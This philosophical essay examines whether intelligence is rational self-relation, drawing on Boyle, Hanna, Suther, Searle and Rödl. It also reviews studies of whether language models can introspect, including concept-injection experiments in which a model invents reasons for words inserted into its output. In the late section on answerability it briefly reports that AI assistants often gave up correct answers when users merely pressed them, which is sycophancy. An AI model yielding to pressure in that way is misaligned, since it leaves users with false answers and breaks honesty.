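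Boyle (2012), in *Essentially Rational Animals*, asks how reason relates to the abilities we share with other animals, such as seeing and wanting. On an additive view, people see and want things much as dogs do and have a separate ability to reflect on what they see and want. On a transformative view, which Boyle defends and traces back at least to Aristotle, reason changes all our main mental abilities and makes our minds different in kind from those of non-rational animals.

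In *Additive Theories of Rationality* (2012), Boyle argues that the additive view has two problems like those of Descartes's division between mind and body. The interaction problem is how perceptions and desires that are independent of reason could affect our thinking in the right way. The unity problem is why someone should think of the animal that has those perceptions and desires as "I" and not as "it". A dog owner can infer from barking that something is burning. But a person who sees smoke herself takes it as her reason to think there is a fire, rather than inferring the fire from the behaviour of an animal inside her.

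Optical illusions are some evidence for the additive view. Two lines can still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are the same length, so at least part of vision seems to work independently of reason. Boyle could answer that this person still decides whether to believe what she sees. *Transformative Theories of Rationality*, a critique of views like his, distinguishes using perception to gain knowledge from reflecting on it. It argues that if other animals don't perceive in precisely the sense we do, they don't perceive at all, which is hard to accept about a dog that catches a ball.

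The dispute affects how we compare minds. If Boyle is right, a person and a dog with the same score on a visual test have used different kinds of ability to get it. If the additive view is right, they may have used the same ability, and the person has another as well.

Boyle's later book, *Transparency and Reflection*, makes his position less clear-cut. According to Roessler in *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, Boyle treats a basic self-awareness as part of all human thinking but reflection as a further accomplishment. Roessler questions whether this fits the transformative view. The difference matters for young children. A three-year-old who says the cat is under the bed, looks, and says "no, it isn't" has corrected herself, though she may be unable to discuss her beliefs as beliefs. A definition of intelligence that required reflection would exclude her, so it seems better to require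 only the basic self-awareness.

### From thermostats to sleepwalkers

A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a setting and turns the heating on or off. A better one could monitor itself by checking its sensor against a second sensor and showing a warning when they disagree. John McCarthy was willing to say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, but neither of these thermostats can ask whether it ought to believe this, as Ana does about the wedding. Most self-monitoring in people doesn't involve reason either. For example, the body detects that it is too hot and sweats without the person judging anything.

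A chess program that rates its own moves is more sophisticated. Suppose its confidence is calibrated, meaning that its estimated chance of winning matches how often it wins. When it gives an 80% chance, for example, it wins about 80% of those games. But the program could calculate the same rating for a move from a stranger's game, so the rating doesn't depend on the move being its own. People can also be answerable for their decisions without being well calibrated. An overconfident surgeon can still give reasons for her decisions and admit that some of them were bad.

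Programmers could give the chess program a file with its name, version and playing strength, but a stored self-description isn't self-awareness. The philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag to tell him he was making a mess. Perry had a correct description of this shopper from the start, but he didn't check his own trolley until he realised that he was that shopper. Someone with amnesia may have lost nearly every description of herself and still know that she is the one who is confused.

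Apes are a harder case. In 1970, Gordon Gallup reported that chimpanzees used a mirror to find and touch spots of dye that he had put on their faces while they were unconscious. They evidently connected the reflection with their own bodies, but recognising one's face is different from treating one's beliefs as answerable to reasons, which a blind person can do without being able to see a reflection. A 2025 study by Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues provides better evidence. Chimpanzees chose between boxes that might contain food. Much as Ana did, they often switched when they got stronger evidence for another box, and they took account of signs that an earlier clue had been misleading.

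Korsgaard would answer that an animal can respond to evidence without thinking of it as a reason. But Hegarty (2025) argues in *Practically Rational Animals* that animals are likely to be self-conscious if they reason about how to reach their goals and come up with new solutions by themselves. He rejects neo-Kantian views that tie rationality to conceptual self-consciousness. If he is right, an ape might satisfy the definition without having the concept "I". The definition alone doesn't settle the matter, because it leaves open how explicit the awareness has to be.

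A six-month-old infant can feel pain, warmth and hunger. This felt side of experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, doesn't require the ability to judge. The infant therefore isn't intelligent on this definition if we consider only what she can do now. Hanna (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Kantbots*, holds that healthy humans, which would include the infant, have innate capacities for intelligence and use them when they mature. But this makes the word "capacity" much weaker. An adult who has never studied Chinese has the capacity to learn it, but she can't speak it.

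A sleepwalker has the full ability but isn't using it. She may unlock the front door and walk down the street, but she has no reasons she could give for doing so. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that people act intentionally when a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to what they do. If someone wakes the sleepwalker and asks why she went out, she will say she didn't know she had. She is still intelligent, because the definition is about what someone is able to do, not everything they do.

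### Three versions of the definition in debates about AI

Negarestani, Suther and Hanna all draw on Kant or Hegel to say what an artificial mind would need, but they disagree about what is essential.

Negarestani defines the human by what people can do, not by their biology. The essential abilities include revising oneself, judging what is valuable, acting on objective knowledge, and dealing deliberately with others by negotiating, persuading or even threatening. A system with a completely different structure could have these abilities. He rejects the idea that a large enough collection of simple intelligent behaviours would amount to general intelligence. He also thinks copying people too closely would be a mistake, because some features of our experience may be accidents of how we are made. His main example is our sense that time flows in one direction, which may not reflect what time is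 really like. He thinks self-revision, which includes identifying and changing these accidental features, is a collective project.

Suther bases his account of intelligence on life. Iron rusts in damp air without intending to, whereas a lion treats a gazelle as prey and a distant tree as a place to rest. The lion has its own purpose, to stay alive and flourish as a lion, and it takes things as good or bad for it through pleasure and pain. Suther already counts this as intelligence. He sees human reason as a reflective way of being an animal, because a lion can't question the ends of its species but people live by norms that they can challenge and have to justify to one another. If he is right, making an artificial intelligence requires making artificial life.

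Hanna writes that "intelligence is rational mindedness" and lists seven components:

- consciousness
- self-consciousness
- sensible cognition, which covers perception, imagination and memory of events
- intellectual cognition, such as judging and inferring
- caring, which covers desires, emotions and feelings
- free will
- practical agency, such as choosing and acting

This is the most demanding of the three versions. Someone who judged carefully and took responsibility for every mistake, but had no feelings, would not qualify. In *The Myth of AI, The Future of Human Intelligence*, Hanna defines self-consciousness as being conscious of one's own consciousness, a second-order state of the kind that Rödl thinks judgement doesn't need.

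The list doesn't mention life. Hanna adds that requirement with a separate argument. He says that we know how to produce consciousness and intelligence, by having children and raising them, and that both are forms of the whole living animal. He compares looking for them in the brain alone to looking for a university in its administration building. The comparison is a good reason to consider more than the brain, but the fact that people produce intelligence by having children shows only that this is one way to produce it.

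| | What is essential | Does it have to be alive? | Is a lion intelligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negarestani | Abilities to revise oneself, judge value, act on knowledge and deal with others | No | It shows intelligent behaviour but not general intelligence |
| Suther | Purposes of one's own and, in humans, norms that people can question | Yes | Yes, in a basic way |
| Hanna | All seven mental capacities together | Yes | Only if it has all seven |

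Only Negarestani's version leaves open what an intelligence is made of, so the three versions can lead to different conclusions about the same machine even when everyone agrees on what it does. Suther's version also fits the definition of intelligence as rational self-relation poorly, because he applies that kind of self-awareness only to human intelligence.

### Why prefer it to a definition based on performance?

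One reason to define intelligence as rational self-relation is that it explains why many people feel sure a look-up table isn't intelligent, even though one could outscore every human on Legg and Hutter's measure. The table contains answers but doesn't hold any of them to be true, so if one were false, it would have nothing to retract. Chollet's definition also excludes the table, but for a different reason.

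Performance can also give a misleading picture of people. Kettner quotes a report about peasants in Uzbekistan who were told that there are no camels in Germany and that the city of B. is in Germany. They could repeat the problem exactly, but when asked whether there were camels in B., they said they didn't know because they had never seen German villages. A test would mark this answer wrong, yet someone who refuses to make claims about places he hasn't seen is taking responsibility for what he says. He has either misunderstood the exercise or declined to take part, but he is clearly answerable to reasons.

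A third reason is that Legg and Hutter's agent never has to ask whether its reward is worth having. People ask whether their careers, their habits and sometimes the tests they are taking are worthwhile, and it seems odd to leave this ability out of a definition of intelligence altogether.

Some people also have a moral or cultural motive for defining intelligence this way. Fuchs (2021) worries in *Menschliche und künstliche Intelligenz* that we increasingly see ourselves as like our machines, and our machines as like us. A definition that begins with self-awareness makes both comparisons harder. This gives people a reason to want the definition to be right, but it isn't evidence that the definition is right.

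### Has the subject changed?

The main complaint against the definition is that it replaces the ordinary and scientific concept of intelligence with another. People call a crow clever when it bends wire into a hook. A teacher who says one pupil is more intelligent than another doesn't mean that the second pupil fails to regard her beliefs as her own. Psychologists study such differences between people, and Kettner sums up what they measure as a talent for success. He quotes research in which this talent predicted performance across many occupations better than any other personality trait. Rational self-relation could hardly predict who will do well at work, since nearly every adult has it.

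Some of the philosophers behind the definition would probably accept the complaint that it is not what "intelligence" means. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard distinguishes reason from intelligence. Intelligence is the ability to learn from experience and solve problems, which many animals have. Reason is the ability to ask whether one's grounds for a belief or an action are good ones. Boyle writes about rationality, and when Kant called himself an intelligence, he was not describing how well he could solve problems. These philosophers give good reasons to think rational self-relation is important, but not to define intelligence by it.

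A defender can reply that a definition need not match ordinary usage. Chollet's definition departs from it too, since it may rank a young child level with an adult. Ordinary usage is also mixed, because people who call a phone clever will often deny that it is really intelligent. One compromise, following Hooke and colleagues, is to treat rational self-relation as the special form that intelligence takes in humans. Crows can then be intelligent, and we can still ask whether a machine has the human form.

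The choice of word matters less than keeping its meaning the same throughout an argument. If we define strength as courage, a crane has no strength, but it can still lift a car.

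## Whether an artificial system could have this self-relation

If intelligence is rational self-relation, there seems to be a short proof that machines will never be more intelligent than people. The exclusion argument runs:

1. Intelligence is rational self-relation.
2. No machine can stand in that relation.
3. Therefore no machine is intelligent.
4. Therefore no machine can be more intelligent than humans.

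Step 4 follows from step 3, because something with no intelligence can't have more of it than we do. The word "can" in the second premise matters because if machines merely lack rational self-relation today, we can't conclude anything from the argument about the machines of 2040. Ruling out a more intelligent machine permanently requires showing that no machine could ever have this self-relation. Whether a machine that did have it could surpass us is a separate question.

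### Having something at stake

Suther takes from Hegel the view that only living things can be intelligent, because only they have purposes of their own. An organism's parts exist for the sake of the whole, and the whole keeps the parts going. The heart pumps blood to the lungs, for example, and the lungs supply the heart with oxygen. The organism's purpose is therefore its own, whatever any designer might have wanted, and things can go well or badly for it. A mouse may die if it misjudges a cat, whereas a chess program is no worse off after losing a game. If nothing could go badly for a thinker, it would seem to have no reason to get anything right.

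Winfield (2009), in *Hegel, Mind, and Mechanism*, also draws on Hegel but stresses the body. He argues that a mind without a body could not receive anything from outside, so it would have no sensations to turn into images. It might produce concepts, but only the purely logical ones that come from thinking about thinking. This is a good argument against a mind made only of thought, but it doesn't exclude robots, which have bodies and receive information through cameras and microphones. Excluding them would require a further condition, such as life.

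The best reply to Suther is that people might create artificial life. He allows for this himself, since he concludes only that artificial intelligence would require artificial life. In 2010, Craig Venter's team assembled a bacterial genome from chemicals, following a sequence stored on a computer, and put it into a cell, which then grew and divided. The team had its own reasons for making the genome, but the bacterium takes in food and repairs itself much as other bacteria do. An artificial origin therefore doesn't seem to prevent something from having a purpose of its own.

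A machine without cells might also qualify. A robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its charger falls far short, because people still do all the repairs. But a robot that had to find its own energy and make its own spare parts, and would fall apart if it didn't, would fit Suther's description of an organism. Anyone who insists that only cells count as life would need a reason other than the argument about purposes.

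It's also unclear why the stake has to be survival. A mathematician who finds an error in her proof is in no danger, and a hunger striker risks his life for a cause. They care about being right, or about being able to justify themselves to other people. Suther could answer that this concern grew out of an animal's concern for its own life. It may well have arisen that way in us, but that doesn't show that it couldn't arise in another way.

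### Goals that come from someone else

Suther also argues that a machine's objectives always derive from its programmers. A language model may have the objective of composing an essay, but only because people built it to do such things. On this view, the model has no interest in the essay.

People get their goals from others too. A girl may practise the violin for years only because her parents make her. At 20, she may give it up, or she may keep playing because she has come to love it. If she keeps playing, the goal is now hers, even though her parents chose it.

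In an essay for Aeon, the philosopher Peter Wolfendale makes this kind of development the test of autonomy. He thinks that a person free of all influence from biology and society would have no reasons to choose anything. Our choices would not really be our own if a single priority, whether from nature or upbringing, fixed all the others. But people have many projects, preferences and principles, and they revise them when they conflict. So for Wolfendale, a system's autonomy depends on whether it can revise its goals, not on who gave them to it.

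AIXI fails this test because it can't revise its goal of collecting reward. AlphaZero also fails. Wolfendale remarks that it could beat the best human players but would never think to flip the board or bribe a judge. He also points out that, after their main training, language models do not keep learning as people do. He expects machines to become wiser and more creative but doesn't think either change would make them autonomous.

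One weakness of the comparison with upbringing is that developers have much more control than parents. A developer who dislikes a model's answers to some moral question can retrain it until they change. If a mother could rewrite her daughter's convictions every night, we would doubt that they were the daughter's own. This is a good reason not to treat a present model's stated values as its own without further evidence. But the objection is to what developers do, and they could instead build a system and then leave it to change its own mind.

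### Symbols and understanding

John Searle's Chinese room, the example of the rulebook for writing Chinese, supports the second premise in a different way. Like the rulebook, a computer program is a set of rules for handling symbols according to their form, without regard to their meaning. Searle concluded that following a program can't be enough for understanding, however good the replies are. A machine that doesn't understand the sentence "The wedding is on the 15th" can't judge that it is true, so it can't be answerable for that judgement.

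Some critics say that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle replied that the person could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside the person, who would still have no idea what the symbols mean. Other critics suggested connecting the program to cameras and mechanical arms, so that the symbol for "hamburger" has some connection with hamburgers. Searle replied that the cameras would only send the person more symbols.

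Searle's reply to the second suggestion seems weaker. Nerve signals from a person's eyes don't carry labels that explain what they mean, yet people come to understand what they see. Searle thought brains have special causal powers that produce understanding, but didn't say what these powers are. Wolfendale objects that the built-in meaning Searle attributes to brain states is as suspicious as a felt quality that nobody can describe.

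Even if Searle is right, his Chinese room argument doesn't establish the second premise of the exclusion argument, unless "machine" just means a computer running a program. He held that people are biological machines and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think. He denied that anything could think merely because it runs a program.

Hanna's essay *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence and Why It Persists*, published by Against Professional Philosophy, makes the stronger claim that digital computers can't match or exceed our mental powers "even in principle". It lists nine arguments, including Searle's. Another relies on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent system of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Hanna claims that people can go beyond this limit and computers can't. But the usual way to see that such a statement is true requires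 knowing that the system is consistent, and people can be wrong about that. Gottlob Frege trusted his system of logic until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902.

Hanna also extends the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out", arguing that no computer can turn false inputs into true outputs, or meaningless inputs into meaningful outputs, as people can. Yet computers routinely correct errors that messages from spacecraft pick up on the way. Hanna could answer that the sender added extra information to make the correction possible. But people also need extra information to correct a falsehood, as Ana needed the invitation to find out the date of her sister's wedding.

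### Kant's conditions as a program

Functionalists think that what makes something a mind is what it does, just as a mousetrap is a mousetrap whether it is made of wood or plastic. Negarestani and Wolfendale both hold a view of this kind, on which any system with the right organisation would have rational self-relation. The difficulty is saying what that organisation is.

The computer scientist Richard Evans tried to find out by turning parts of Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* into a program called the Apperception Engine, which he and his colleagues described in *Making Sense of Sensory Input* (2021). The program receives a sequence of sensor readings and looks for a short theory that explains them. The theory lists objects and their properties, describes their initial state, and gives rules for how they change. Suppose a light sensor reads on, on, off, on, on, off. The program might propose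 a hidden property that cycles through three values, with the light off at the third. It could then predict the next reading or fill in a missing one.

Many theories fit any short sequence, so Evans added conditions based on Kant's account of what unifies experience. Some relation has to connect every object with the rest, directly or through other objects. Every property has to belong to a set of alternatives that exclude one another, as "on" excludes "off". The program searches for the simplest theory that meets these conditions. It did better than the neural networks Evans and colleagues compared it with, and it matched human performance on a set of sequence puzzles from intelligence tests.

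Ana's two beliefs about the wedding conflicted only because one person held them both. Similarly, "on" and "off" conflict in the Apperception Engine only within a single theory. But the programmers decided that shorter theories are better, and the program can't evaluate that decision. Its theories also describe the sensors and whatever affects them, so they include nothing like Kant's "I think". The program shows that we can state part of what Kant meant by the unity of experience precisely enough for a computer to carry it out, but it doesn't show that a computer can be aware of a judgement as its own.

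### Can language models report their own states?

Language models readily produce statements about themselves, but they learned to do so from text that people wrote. When a model outputs "I'm not sure", the words may describe its own state or repeat what people say in similar contexts. Researchers have therefore looked for self-reports that a model could not have copied from its training text.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether models can predict their own behaviour. For example, a model might have to continue a series of numbers and, in a separate conversation, predict whether its continuation would be even or odd. Before training, models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. After GPT-4o was trained on examples of its own behaviour, its accuracy on new sets of questions rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

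Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o to predict the behaviour of a weaker model, Llama 70B, from examples. Llama, trained on the same number of examples, predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did. They concluded that Llama had some access to itself that an observer lacked. The method worked only on simple tasks and failed when models had to predict features of long outputs such as stories. When asked whether its answer would be an even number, a model may also have succeeded by starting to work out the answer and then checking it, much as a person might say a word silently to find out whether it rhymes.

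Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that two different models may predict Llama differently for reasons unrelated to introspection. A better comparison is between two models that differ only in the random numbers used to start training. Song and colleagues tested 21 open models on grammar, without training any of them to predict itself. For a pair such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", they measured which sentence the model gave the higher probability, and separately asked it which was better English.

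If a model could consult its own knowledge, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. Song and colleagues found no such advantage, although the models usually answered the grammar questions correctly. This is stronger evidence against such access than a failure to answer would be, because the models clearly understood the task. But the finding concerns only one kind of knowledge, and a model without access to that might still have access to something else.

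### Injected concepts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed a model's internal state and asked whether it noticed. Lindsey works for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models used in the experiments. A model's activations are the numbers that pass from one layer of its network to the next. To find the pattern for a concept such as dust, Lindsey recorded the activations when the model received the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for requests about other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a "thought", asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern to its activations while it answered.

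At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the concept, so that it couldn't have worked out the answer from its own words. The injections didn't make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. In one of the failed trials, Lindsey injected the concept of an ocean, and the model denied detecting anything, then added that the ocean was calm.

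A second experiment bears more directly on whether a model treats anything as its own. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's answer and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. It usually said the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before the inserted word, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason. Injecting the concept afterwards had no such effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on the written conversation.

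People also invent reasons for what they do, so the model's invented reason isn't enough to show that it knows nothing about itself. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers secretly swapped some of the photographs and asked people to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

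*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a later study of the same ability, mentions that other researchers have reproduced the detection of injected concepts in open models, including on a task where the answer isn't "yes" or "no". But researchers don't agree on what this ability is.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspect that models detect only that something is unusual. That would have been enough to succeed in Lindsey's trials, where the activations were unusual exactly when he had injected something. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone but used a prompt describing the model as obsessed with some topic. Lindsey's result had roughly replicated in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, but both models often reported an injected thought in the new trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a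 third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish injection from prompt manipulation.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, reply that noticing an unusual internal state can be a form of introspection if the report depends on that state. They gave three open models a text with ten labelled positions and injected a concept at one position or at none. The models picked the right position in 44% to 66% of injected trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing, although the researchers had selected concepts that the models located well. The researchers also found that one small group of components affected whether a model reported a change, and another affected which position it named.

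A model may need little self-knowledge to report accurately on its own internal state. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered how the model OLMo 3 32B internally represented one of nine sentences, then asked it which one. It answered correctly 89.6% of the time when they altered the first layer and 37.7% when they altered a slightly later one, compared with 11.1% for guessing. A simple classifier that read the model's activations got 99.1% in the first case, and 37.2% on an untrained version of the network with random connections. The location of the change is therefore easy to detect from the activations, and a model that can report it may be unable to report much else about itself.

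A model's reports also depend on what it has just read. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model reported injected concepts only 0.3% of the time by default, although its activations contained clear signs of them. After it read a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, it reported them 39.9% of the time, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's denial that it notices an injected concept is therefore weak evidence that it has no information about the concept.

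### Preferences that a model can describe

Detecting an injected concept is an unusual task that has little to do with the reasons for a decision. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary self-knowledge. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as choosing for Gregor Samsa between washing machines that differed in noise, price and other features. Each character had hidden numerical preferences, and the training data showed only which option was correct. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how much weight it gave each feature.

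After 1,000 training steps, the model chose well but described its preferences badly. The correlation between the weights it reported and the weights implied by its choices was only 0.25. By step 3,000 it was 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences. Over the same period, the match between its choices and the secret preferences improved only from 0.82 to 0.92. Smaller models learned to choose about as well without learning to describe how they chose.

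Atkinson and colleagues also found that the accurate models used more of the same internal parts for choosing and for reporting. They suggest that a model can describe a preference only if it stores the preference early enough in its network for the parts that produce descriptions to use it. Zou and colleagues cite related 2026 work by Gurnee and colleagues on which internal representations a model can put into words. If these results hold for ordinary models, they will be some evidence that a model can report the actual basis of a choice and doesn't always invent a plausible one.

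### From accurate reports to answerability

Suppose a medical model gives heavy weight to a patient's postcode in a diagnosis and accurately reports this. The report lets a doctor ask whether the postcode is a good reason for the diagnosis. A system that is answerable to reasons would justify using the postcode, perhaps by mentioning a local outbreak, or change the diagnosis. A system that reported the weight correctly but kept using it without justification would have self-knowledge but would not be answerable to reasons.

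Reliable self-report would therefore give us part of what answerability requires, because nobody can challenge a system's actual reasons if it always gives false ones. But a report describes what the system does, and being answerable also involves what it ought to do. Singh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number goes above a threshold. The program's reports would be accurate, but it would have no view about its activations.

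People can also be answerable without accurate introspection. Those who defended the wrong photograph were mistaken about their choice, but they could still admit the mistake when the researchers explained the trick. Suther's driver doesn't have to introspect either, but she must be able to justify her actions to other people on the road.

A more direct test would challenge a model's conclusions, sometimes with good reasons and sometimes with bad ones. If Ana's assistant program had booked a hotel for the 14th, the test would check whether it canceled the booking without being told to when it learned that the wedding was on the 15th, and whether it kept the date when someone merely insisted that it was wrong. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that AI assistants often abandoned correct answers when users asked whether they were sure. Those assistants were responding to pressure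 rather than to reasons. Newer models may do better, but the experiments on introspection don't test this.

Even if a model passed every such test, Suther would still ask whether it was alive, and Searle would ask what produced its answers. A functionalist would say that a system has everything rational self-relation involves if it reliably keeps its commitments consistent, corrects them for good reasons and responds to challenges from others. The experiments don't show which view is right. There is currently good reason to doubt that language models have rational self-relation, but no good proof that machines never could.

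### Unintelligent machines that do better than people

Even if the exclusion argument is sound, machines might still exceed human cognitive abilities. Suppose a program correctly diagnoses 95 out of 100 patients and the best doctors correctly diagnose 85. According to the argument, the program has no intelligence, but its diagnoses are still better, and a patient who wants to know what is wrong should consult it.

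The stronger conclusion also requires the premise that nothing without rational self-relation can do better than people at cognitive tasks. Calculators are a counterexample for arithmetic, but someone could limit the premise to harder tasks, such as research. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested mostly responded to criticism of their papers by adding caveats. A researcher who regards her mistakes as hers to correct would probably have done better. But developers might train an agent to respond well to criticism without giving it rational self-relation, so experiments are needed to determine whether the task requires it.

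Hanna grants that computers do some things much faster and more accurately than we do. He says this is no more significant for philosophy than machines' ability to lift heavier weights, because it concerns only "certain mechanical tasks". This is plausible for multiplication but less clear for finding proofs that mathematicians had failed to find, unless "mechanical" means anything a machine can do. Under that definition, no achievement by a machine could count against his claim.

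A defender could instead say that machines don't really diagnose, remember or prove anything, because only a rational being can. Machines then couldn't exceed our ability to diagnose illness, because they wouldn't have that ability. Boyle's transformative view of the human mind might encourage this reply. But the reply changes only how we describe the result. The program would still identify more illnesses correctly than the doctors.

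Some acts do depend on who performs them. A program can write a better apology than most people, but an apology counts only if it comes from someone responsible for the wrong. Likewise, if machines lack rational self-relation, they can't make promises, so they can't outdo us at keeping them. A program might work out the terms of a contract better than any lawyer, but a person would still have to sign it. In nearly all of medicine, engineering and mathematics, however, we can judge the work without knowing who or what did it.

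## Whether the self-relation definition leaves room for anything beyond human cognition

The exclusion argument depends on the claim that no machine can have rational self-relation. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that one day a machine does have it. The machine makes judgements, treats them as its own and changes them for good reasons. It is then intelligent on this definition, and we might expect a better machine to be more intelligent than people. The ceiling argument concludes that this can't happen:

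1. Intelligence is rational self-relation.
2. A being either has this relation or lacks it.
3. Humans have it.
4. Whatever can be thought is open in principle to any being that has it.
5. Therefore nothing is more intelligent than humans in kind.

The words "in kind" limit the conclusion, so a machine could still think faster than people and know more. But it could not be to people what people are to dogs, because premise 2 rules out having more of the relation than we do, and premise 4 rules out thoughts that would require a higher form of that relation.

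### Who accepts the premises?

The argument is a reconstruction. Sebastian Rödl comes closest to holding it, but he writes about judgement, not intelligence or machines. In a review of *Self-Consciousness*, Longuenesse writes that Rödl's 2007 book defined self-consciousness as the power to think of oneself as oneself. At that time, Rödl treated it as a power that sets rational beings apart from the rest of nature.

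Rödl's 2018 book, *Self-Consciousness and Objectivity*, goes much further. He now rejects the picture of judgement as "a psychic endowment of a certain species, Homo sapiens" (quoted in Mulder 2024, *Reading Rödl*). For Rödl, whether a judgement is valid depends only on what is judged, not on who judges it. When Ana judges that her sister's wedding is on the 15th, whether she is right depends on the date of the wedding, not on her being human.

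Schwenkler's review of *Reading Rödl* quotes Rödl's answer to the question of what he is: "I am of no kind." If there is no specifically human kind of thinking, no other kind can surpass it. A contributor to the volume sees an affinity with Averroes, who held in the twelfth century that all humans share one intellect. On that view, a thinking machine would presumably share it too, so we couldn't rank the machine's intellect above ours. Elizabeth Anscombe objected that if the intellect is also what makes us human, we would all be one human being, which she found "too absurd to be credited". Rödl accepts that thinkers are individuals, such as John or Bob. But individuals can differ in how well they think, even if they don't belong to different kinds.

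Negarestani and Kant each accept part of the argument.

| Premise | Rödl | Negarestani | Kant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intelligence is rational self-relation | Says something similar of judgement | Roughly, with the stress on revising oneself | Calls a self-aware thinker "an intelligence" |
| 2. A being has it or lacks it | Yes, for judgement | Sees a sharp lower boundary, but degrees above it | Does not say so directly |
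| 3. Humans have it | Yes, but not as a trait of our species | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Everything thinkable is open to whoever has it | Yes | Only if we keep revising ourselves | No |

### Inside the circle

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked how people can be equals when they differ in every ability. He answered with the idea of a range property, such as being inside a circle. A point near the centre and a point near the edge are both inside, and neither is more inside than the other. Rawls thought the capacity for a sense of justice works the same way, so that everyone who has it to a certain minimum degree has the same claim to justice, however far others exceed that minimum.

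Rational self-relation could be a range property too. Thinkers differ in how consistent their beliefs are, how far those beliefs respond to reasons, and how well they know their own grounds. Ana and her uncle are both answerable to reasons, but Ana responds to them better. She changed her mind about the wedding date after looking at a calendar and an invitation, while her uncle might insist on the wrong date until the bride phoned him.

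Some philosophers in this tradition also allow degrees. Negarestani's *Intelligence and Spirit* uses the acronym CHILD, for "Concept-Having Intelligence of Low Degree", to describe a human infant or a new machine that is just beginning to be accountable for what it thinks (Moynihan 2019, *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist*). Mulder summarises an essay on Rödl in which Christopher Peacocke argues that someone can judge without having the concept of judgement. Such a thinker would know only tacitly what makes a judgement correct, while others could also state it, which gives at least two levels of self-awareness.

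Rödl's account makes it difficult to describe some of these differences. He claims that judging something and judging that one judges it are the same judgement. Stang (2021), in a review of *Self-Consciousness and Objectivity*, points out that this makes it hard to express the thought that we might be wrong. "I may judge that it is raining when it isn't" normally makes sense. But if "I judge that it is raining" is the same judgement as "it is raining", we can replace one with the other. The result, "it may be raining when it isn't", is a contradiction.

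Suspending judgement raises a similar problem. Stang has no view on whether the fatality rate of COVID-19 is above 0.4%. The rate either is or isn't above 0.4%. But if "the rate is above 0.4%" means the same as "I judge that the rate is above 0.4%", and likewise for "the rate isn't above 0.4%", this truism implies that he has a view after all. Rödl could reply that the two judgements are the same only when they stand alone, not when they are parts of a longer thought. Stang thinks this reply would bring back a distinction Rödl rejects, between a thought and the act of affirming it.

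Any account of judgement needs to allow for mistakes and open questions, because thinkers differ greatly in how often they are wrong and how well they know when to withhold judgement. Lucy O'Brien, another contributor to *Reading Rödl*, suggests that someone who knows a fact can reason both from the fact and from their own judgement about it, and that these two powers coincide. When the person is mistaken, the powers no longer coincide. If O'Brien is right, they could coincide more often in one thinker than in another.

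### One capacity, used well or badly?

A defender of the ceiling argument can accept all these differences and say that thinkers have the same capacity but exercise it more or less well. Kant explained error in roughly this way, saying that we make mistakes when our senses influence our understanding without our noticing. Someone who adds up a column of figures wrongly because she is tired still knows how to add. And when Ana looks for the invitation, she is already trying to have consistent, well-grounded beliefs, so a being that always succeeded at this would meet her own standard rather than a higher one.

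We can test this reply by imagining an agent that never holds contradictory beliefs and always knows why it believes what it does. Consistency is easy for a creature with three beliefs, so suppose the agent has as many beliefs as a human adult. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak considered a computer that checks beliefs for consistency by trying every combination of true and false. He calculated that 20 billion years would not be enough to check 138 independent beliefs, even if the computer checked each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton. There are much better methods for many sets of beliefs, but no person can compare each new belief with everything else she believes.

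Perhaps a reasonable person shouldn't even aim for perfect consistency. Suppose a historian writes a book with 500 claims and is 99% sure of each. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 500 are true is about 0.7%. She has good reason to believe each claim and also to believe that at least one is false, though these beliefs can't all be true. She could avoid the conflict by giving each claim a probability of 99% instead of simply believing it. People can do this for a few claims but hardly for everything they think.

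Knowing one's own grounds is a harder case for the defender. In the experiment with swapped photographs, people were awake and willing to answer, and most still gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. By Chalmers's rule of thumb for capacities, when willing people regularly fail in good conditions, the capacity itself is probably limited.

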